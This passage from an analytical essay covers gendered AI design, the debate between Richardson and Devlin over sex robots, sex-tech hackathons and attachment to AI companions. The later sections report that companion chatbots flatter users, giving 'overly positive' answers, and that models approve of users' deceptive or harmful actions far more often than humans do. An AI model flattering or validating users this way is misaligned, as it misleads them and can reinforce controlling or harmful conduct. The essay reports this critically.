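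There is also evidence that customer preference plays a part, though customers do not always prefer women. In the early 2000s BMW sold a car in Germany with a female navigation voice. Male drivers did not want to take directions from a woman and demanded a recall, so BMW switched to a male voice and recast the system as a "co-pilot". This fits the experiment with AI managers, in that people may welcome a female machine that helps them but resent one that tells them what to do. But such a preference is itself a stereotype, so a company that follows its customers still passes on their society's view of women.

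Sales figures cannot establish what people want, because people can only buy what companies offer. Three doll companies told BuzzFeed News that male dolls made up 10% to 25% of their sales, but the companies had no data on who bought them. In a 2018 YouGov survey in Italy, 20% of women said they would like to try a sex doll. That doesn't mean they would buy one, but it suggests that an industry that caters almost exclusively to men may be missing some customers.

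Better evidence would come from the design process. Internal documents and interviews could show whether a team discussed a film before or after it decided to make its product female. Researchers could also randomly assign designers to watch fembot films or unrelated films, then compare the assistants they propose. Comparing countries would also help. Siri launched in 2011 with a female voice in the United States and a male one in Britain, although audiences in both countries had watched much the same science fiction.

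Apple may hold the most useful data on customers' preferences, which is the voice people pick when the device doesn't choose one for them. If most chose a male or neutral voice, a general preference for women could not explain the years of female defaults. A majority for the female voice would be harder to interpret, because many of those customers had already listened to the old Siri for a decade.

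## Devlin's case for redesign over a ban, and the rise of AI companions

In 2015 Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist at De Montfort University in Leicester, founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots. Devlin published a reply that September, and the two later debated in the media. Both thought the machines were sexist, but Richardson wanted to stop them while Devlin wanted people to design different ones.

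### Richardson's case against the machines

Richardson was answering David Levy, who predicted in *Love and Sex with Robots* that society would welcome sex robots and used prostitution as a model for them. In *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*, Richardson accepted the comparison but saw it as a strong argument against the robots. She argued that when a man pays for sex, only his wishes count, and he treats the woman as a thing. A robot has no wishes, so it suits this arrangement, and she expected it to reinforce the same inequality between people. Richardson and Odlind (2022) later wrote in *Man-Made Women* that the robots continue the dehumanisation of women and girls as "sexual property".

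Nobody can wrong a doll, so the argument needs a link between how a man treats a doll and how he treats women, which for Richardson is empathy. In Huck's *You should probably stop having sex with robots*, Richardson distinguishes sex robots from vibrators by arguing that using a humanlike thing as a sex object damages a person's capacity for empathy and trust. Her position paper quotes men who buy sex, including one who compared it to "renting a girlfriend or wife". The quotations show that these men cared little about the women they paid, but not that a doll would make anyone care less, since the men may have lacked empathy before they paid for sex.

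Other scholars reject the comparison with prostitution. According to Inverse's *Anti-Sex Robot Activists Might Be Wrong About the Future*, the philosopher John Danaher and two colleagues objected that Richardson treats all sex work as exploitative. Hancock (2020), in *Should society accept sex robots?*, also disputes the similarities the campaign sees between sex workers and robots. Even if Richardson is wrong about sex work, she could still be right that a compliant doll makes a man behave worse towards women, but she does not test this claim in her paper.

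Her argument is stronger against Levy's suggestion that robots would reduce prostitution. She points out that the share of men who said they had ever paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000, even though dolls and vibrators were already on sale. These figures don't support Levy's suggestion, though they can't show what would have happened without the substitutes.

The campaign made its argument about isolation in Feminist Current's *An open letter on the dangers of normalizing sex dolls*, which cites research that strong relationships are good for people and that weaker social ties contribute to mental distress. The letter concludes that society should restrain practices that encourage isolation. It assumes that sex robots do so, although some owners may have been isolated before they bought one.

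Devlin answered this worry in her 2021 essay by noting that people had feared the same of writing, the printing press and television. She added that a machine could join a person's circle of friends without replacing anyone in it. The history is a good reason to distrust alarm about new technology, but it does not settle this case, because some AI companions are sold as girlfriends and the earlier technologies were not.

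### Devlin's reply

Devlin's original reply appeared in The Conversation, and her university, Goldsmiths, reprinted it as *In defence of sex machines*. In it, she agrees with some of Richardson's misgivings and says that a discussion of gender in robotics is long overdue. She calls a ban "shortsighted" because she sees a machine as a blank slate that people could use to rethink sex and gender. She also asks why a sex robot should be male or female at all.

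She also accused the campaign of demanding silence before anyone had a chance to speak. The accusation is harsh, given that the position paper said a campaign would promote discussion, but Huck reports that Richardson called for an outright ban.

Elsewhere Devlin has argued that a ban would be impractical. Her claim that no sex robots exist supports this argument, since a law would have to specify how much movement or conversation turns a doll into a robot. But legislators can instead define a product by its appearance and purpose. The US House of Representatives passed the CREEPER Act, a bill against childlike sex dolls that the campaign supported. The difficulty of drafting a law is therefore a weak reason to reject a ban on adult dolls.

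Devlin's therapeutic argument was more speculative. Psychologists had tried virtual reality in their work, and some had proposed it for treating sex offenders. Devlin thought sex robots could extend this approach, subject to ethical considerations. She cited no trial with a robot, and a supervised session in a clinic differs greatly from a doll that an offender keeps at home. Two years later, in *Beyond sex robots*, she told Wilton that sex technology could help people whose physical or psychological difficulties prevent them from having a sex life. This more modest claim is easier to defend, and it doesn't require a robot that looks like a woman.

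The suggestion about offenders gave the campaign some grounds for its later attack on academics. Richardson and Odlind accuse scholars of technology ethics of siding "with pornographers", and cite Devlin among those who credit the dolls with extraordinary benefits. That description fits Levy much better than Devlin, who had criticised the pornified female robot since 2015. Richardson and Odlind open their case with Sergi Santos and his doll Samantha, the example that she and Belton had used in "The Measure of a Woman". They say the campaign changed its name to the Campaign Against Porn Robots in 2021 because they regard sex as a mutual act between human beings.

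Devlin also argues that more women should shape the technology. In 2015 she pointed to smartphones too big for many women's hands and to pacemakers suitable for only 20% of women. In a 2026 Byline Times interview, *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel*, she added that Apple released its Health app without a way to track periods. Designers overlooked women in each of these examples, whereas sex doll makers think about women's bodies constantly and give paying men what they believe those men want. A woman on the team would probably notice a missing period tracker, but she might have little power to change a doll that already sells.

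### Designs without a human body

Devlin's alternative was to design sex robots that don't copy people. Prospect's *Intimacy rebooted* argues that sex toys have moved away from realistic anatomy, which buyers no longer expect, while sex robots still imitate a woman's whole body. A designer who combined the two could choose whatever features give the most pleasure, such as "a velvet body, 10 arms to hold you".

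In December 2016 Devlin and Hacksmiths, a student technology society at Goldsmiths, tried this out at a hackathon, where small teams build prototypes in a day or two. Lewis, in *Report from Goldsmiths’ Sex Tech Hackathon*, counted more than 50 participants and 14 projects. One team converted the children's toy Bop It into a remote control for sex toys. Others made soft robotic tentacles and clothes that signal consent. The judges gave the main prize to Lovepad, a soft robot for non-binary users. According to Bela, whose electronics the team used, a pressure sensor controlled the strength of the robot's vibration.

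The second event, in November 2017, produced 17 projects. Ferreira (2017), in *At Sex Tech Hack, the more you moan, the more it vibrates*, describes a blanket full of vibrators that two researchers based on the myth in which Zeus takes the form of golden rain to seduce a woman. The user watches an augmented reality image of the rain falling on her body, and the vibrators stimulate the places it touches. Another team built a hammock with bands that stimulate parts of the body, and planned to add voice control so that people with physical disabilities could use it. One participant still used the idea of a humanlike machine, in a virtual reality app that simulated sex with a robot.

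These prototypes show that people can imagine other designs when invited to, which counts against the idea that technology makes the fembot inevitable. It is less clear whether the designs can compete. Devlin told Wilton that venture capital funds often have clauses forbidding investment in adult businesses, so start-ups rely on wealthy individuals. The large sex-toy companies stayed away from the second hackathon, although the organisers had approached some of them.

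Devlin's own research points to another problem with the proposal. Makers and owners of dolls told her and Locatelli that they valued affection more than sexual gratification. A vibrating blanket may give more pleasure than a doll, but it can't ask about its user's day. In Dazed's *Forget creepy robots*, Devlin predicted that humanoid sex robots would remain clickbait and that the future lay in softer technology. She was right to doubt the robots, but chatbots have since become far more popular as companions than the soft devices she proposed.

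### Why people bond with chatbots

Devlin had already argued in 2021 that people can feel affection for a friendly chatbot even if it has no body. As evidence, she observed that people get furious at machines that tell them off, which would make little sense if they saw the machines as mere tools. She responded to the objection that nobody can love something unaware of their existence by saying that millions of people already love someone from afar who has no idea of their feelings.

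In an interview with Byline Times, Devlin repeats this explanation and describes what has changed. People have long formed attachments to celebrities and characters in novels, and have put on the radio to hear a human voice. Large language models, the software behind current chatbots, can follow a conversation for much longer than earlier programs could, so the object of the attachment now replies convincingly. Devlin used to hear from users who knowingly suspended their disbelief, but some now tell her, "I know it's not real, but my one is real."

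That sentence is hard to explain with her theory, because a reader who cries over a character in a novel doesn't usually claim that this one character exists. Yet many users seem to hold a similar middle position. Queen Street Medical's *Sex Machina* describes one group who think such attachments are deluded and another who believe their companions are sentient, with most people somewhere in between.

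Psychologists disagree about how strong the bonds are. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports a review of 12 studies which found that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots. The studies did not establish attachment in the strict psychological sense, or a distinct behavioural addiction. A bond can still cause suffering without meeting either definition. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University found that some users spent days crying and could not eat or sleep after an update to ChatGPT in August 2025 made companions seem colder, according to Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*.

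Chatbots also provide a better test of Richardson's prediction about isolation than sex robots, which hardly anyone owns. Some early results support her prediction. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. Unhappy people may confide more, so this association does not establish that the chatbots harmed them. Science Focus also mentions Canadian research from March 2026 suggesting that chatbots may worsen loneliness over time.

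Devlin told Byline Times that suicides linked to chatbots are "edge" cases among millions of users, but insisted that nobody should dismiss them. Comparing deaths with total users leaves out milder harms such as dependence. She also concedes that companies keep their data private, so researchers must rely on discussion forums and users' own reports. These sources can show that some people are happy with a companion, but not what proportion are.

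In *Do the dead have free expression?* (Index on Censorship, 2025), Devlin accepts that many bereaved users find comfort in "griefbots", chatbots that imitate the dead. But the dead person may never have agreed to the imitation and cannot object to what it says. Her usual defence of private attachments, that they harm nobody, is therefore harder to apply to a copy of someone else.

### The regulation Devlin wants

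Companies have a good deal of power over users who depend on their AI companions. net.wars' *Intimacy capitalism* (2026) contrasts Devlin's more positive view of these relationships with the prospect of a subscription service that ends a relationship when the customer stops paying. Devlin shares some of this concern and told Plutopia News Network that regulation should hold technology companies accountable.

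As with sex robots, Devlin would rather change social media than keep people away from it. She told Byline Times that she opposes the British government's planned ban for under-16s, which she calls "vibes-based rather than evidence-based". She would instead change what the platforms' algorithms promote and stop endless scrolling and autoplay. She complains that regulators move slowly and impose fines too small to matter to the companies. She also wants people to have more control over AI features that companies switch on by default.

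A chatbot companion has no feed to rearrange, so these measures would need adapting. The Bennett School (2025), a school of public policy at Cambridge, points out that Britain's Online Safety Act covers companions when they enable users to share content, but does not cover designs that lead users to believe a chatbot cares about them. A rule in the spirit of Devlin's proposals might require companies to give notice before altering or withdrawing a companion, which would address the distress Banks recorded without a ban.

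### Gender and validation

Gender is no longer central to Devlin's explanation of why people become attached to AI companions. In 2021 she wrote that a companion's gender might matter a great deal to many users. She later told Byline Times that the bond comes from a general human wish to feel understood, and made no distinction between men and women. She returned to gender when the interviewer asked about "tech bros", arguing that the men who run AI companies build technology in their own image. openDemocracy's *The Illusion of Neutral Technology* (2026) introduces a podcast in which she discusses "AI boyfriends" alongside data centres, exploited workers and the loss of marginalised voices. Her feminist criticism now focuses more on who controls the industry than on the shape of its products.

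AI boyfriends complicate the claim Devlin made with Belton in 2020 that the wish for a validating fembot is a male fantasy. The available figures show that the market is large, but they don't separate men from women, or male companions from female ones. Devlin estimates that apps such as Replika and Character.AI have perhaps 20 to 30 million users, and she cites a government institute's finding that 4% of people in the UK use chatbots for emotional purposes every day. The software company Norton reported in January 2026 that 67% of online daters worldwide were open to dating a chatbot, though that does not mean they had dated one.

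Science Focus interviewed two users whose accounts suggest that validation appeals to both sexes. Vera, a married woman of 44, has a male AI companion called Teddy. Rob, a software engineer over 40, wrote the platform that runs his AI girlfriend, Lani. The magazine also questioned both chatbots, and the psychologist Thao Ha found their answers about Vera and Rob "overly positive and completely appreciative". Rob sometimes has to tell Lani to cut down on the compliments.

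The characters still follow gender stereotypes. Teddy has a strong jaw and likes woodworking. Lani is a freckled 27-year-old, and one of the chatbot's answers expresses regret that it cannot cook Rob dinner. Two people are weak evidence about millions of users, but they suggest that the 2020 claim might need revising, because women also want validation from a machine and users of both sexes may want it from a conventional man or woman. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companies are partly responsible because they sell intimacy through manipulative design and racialised and gendered appearances.

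### Submissive chatbots and violence against women

Diverting Hate's *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse* argues that a female companion who never says no encourages misogynistic expectations of women. On this view, a man who gets used to obedience may come to resent a woman's refusal and respond with control or violence. Richardson makes a similar argument about dolls and empathy, but unlike a doll, a chatbot can also praise the man for what he does.

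There is good evidence that chatbots comply. Diverting Hate cites a 2026 study in which leading AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including actions that involved deception or harm. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist, ran Teddy's and Lani's answers through text analysis software and described the result as a partner who never gets angry.

There is much less evidence about how users then treat women. Ha thinks an AI partner could reinforce jealous or controlling behaviour in somebody already prone to it, but this is an expert's expectation, not a measured effect. Bazazi and colleagues did not study how participants in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiment behaved in their relationships. To test the claim, researchers would have to track men who take up submissive companions and similar men who don't, and compare how they treat their partners before and afterwards. Without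 the earlier measurement, a difference between the groups might only mean that controlling men choose submissive chatbots.

The argument also leaves out male companions. Vera spent five years with a man who tried to control her, and Teddy's description of its own character begins with the word "possessive". If a submissive girlfriend can teach men to expect obedience, a boyfriend whose possessiveness looks like devotion might teach women to tolerate control, though both claims are equally speculative.
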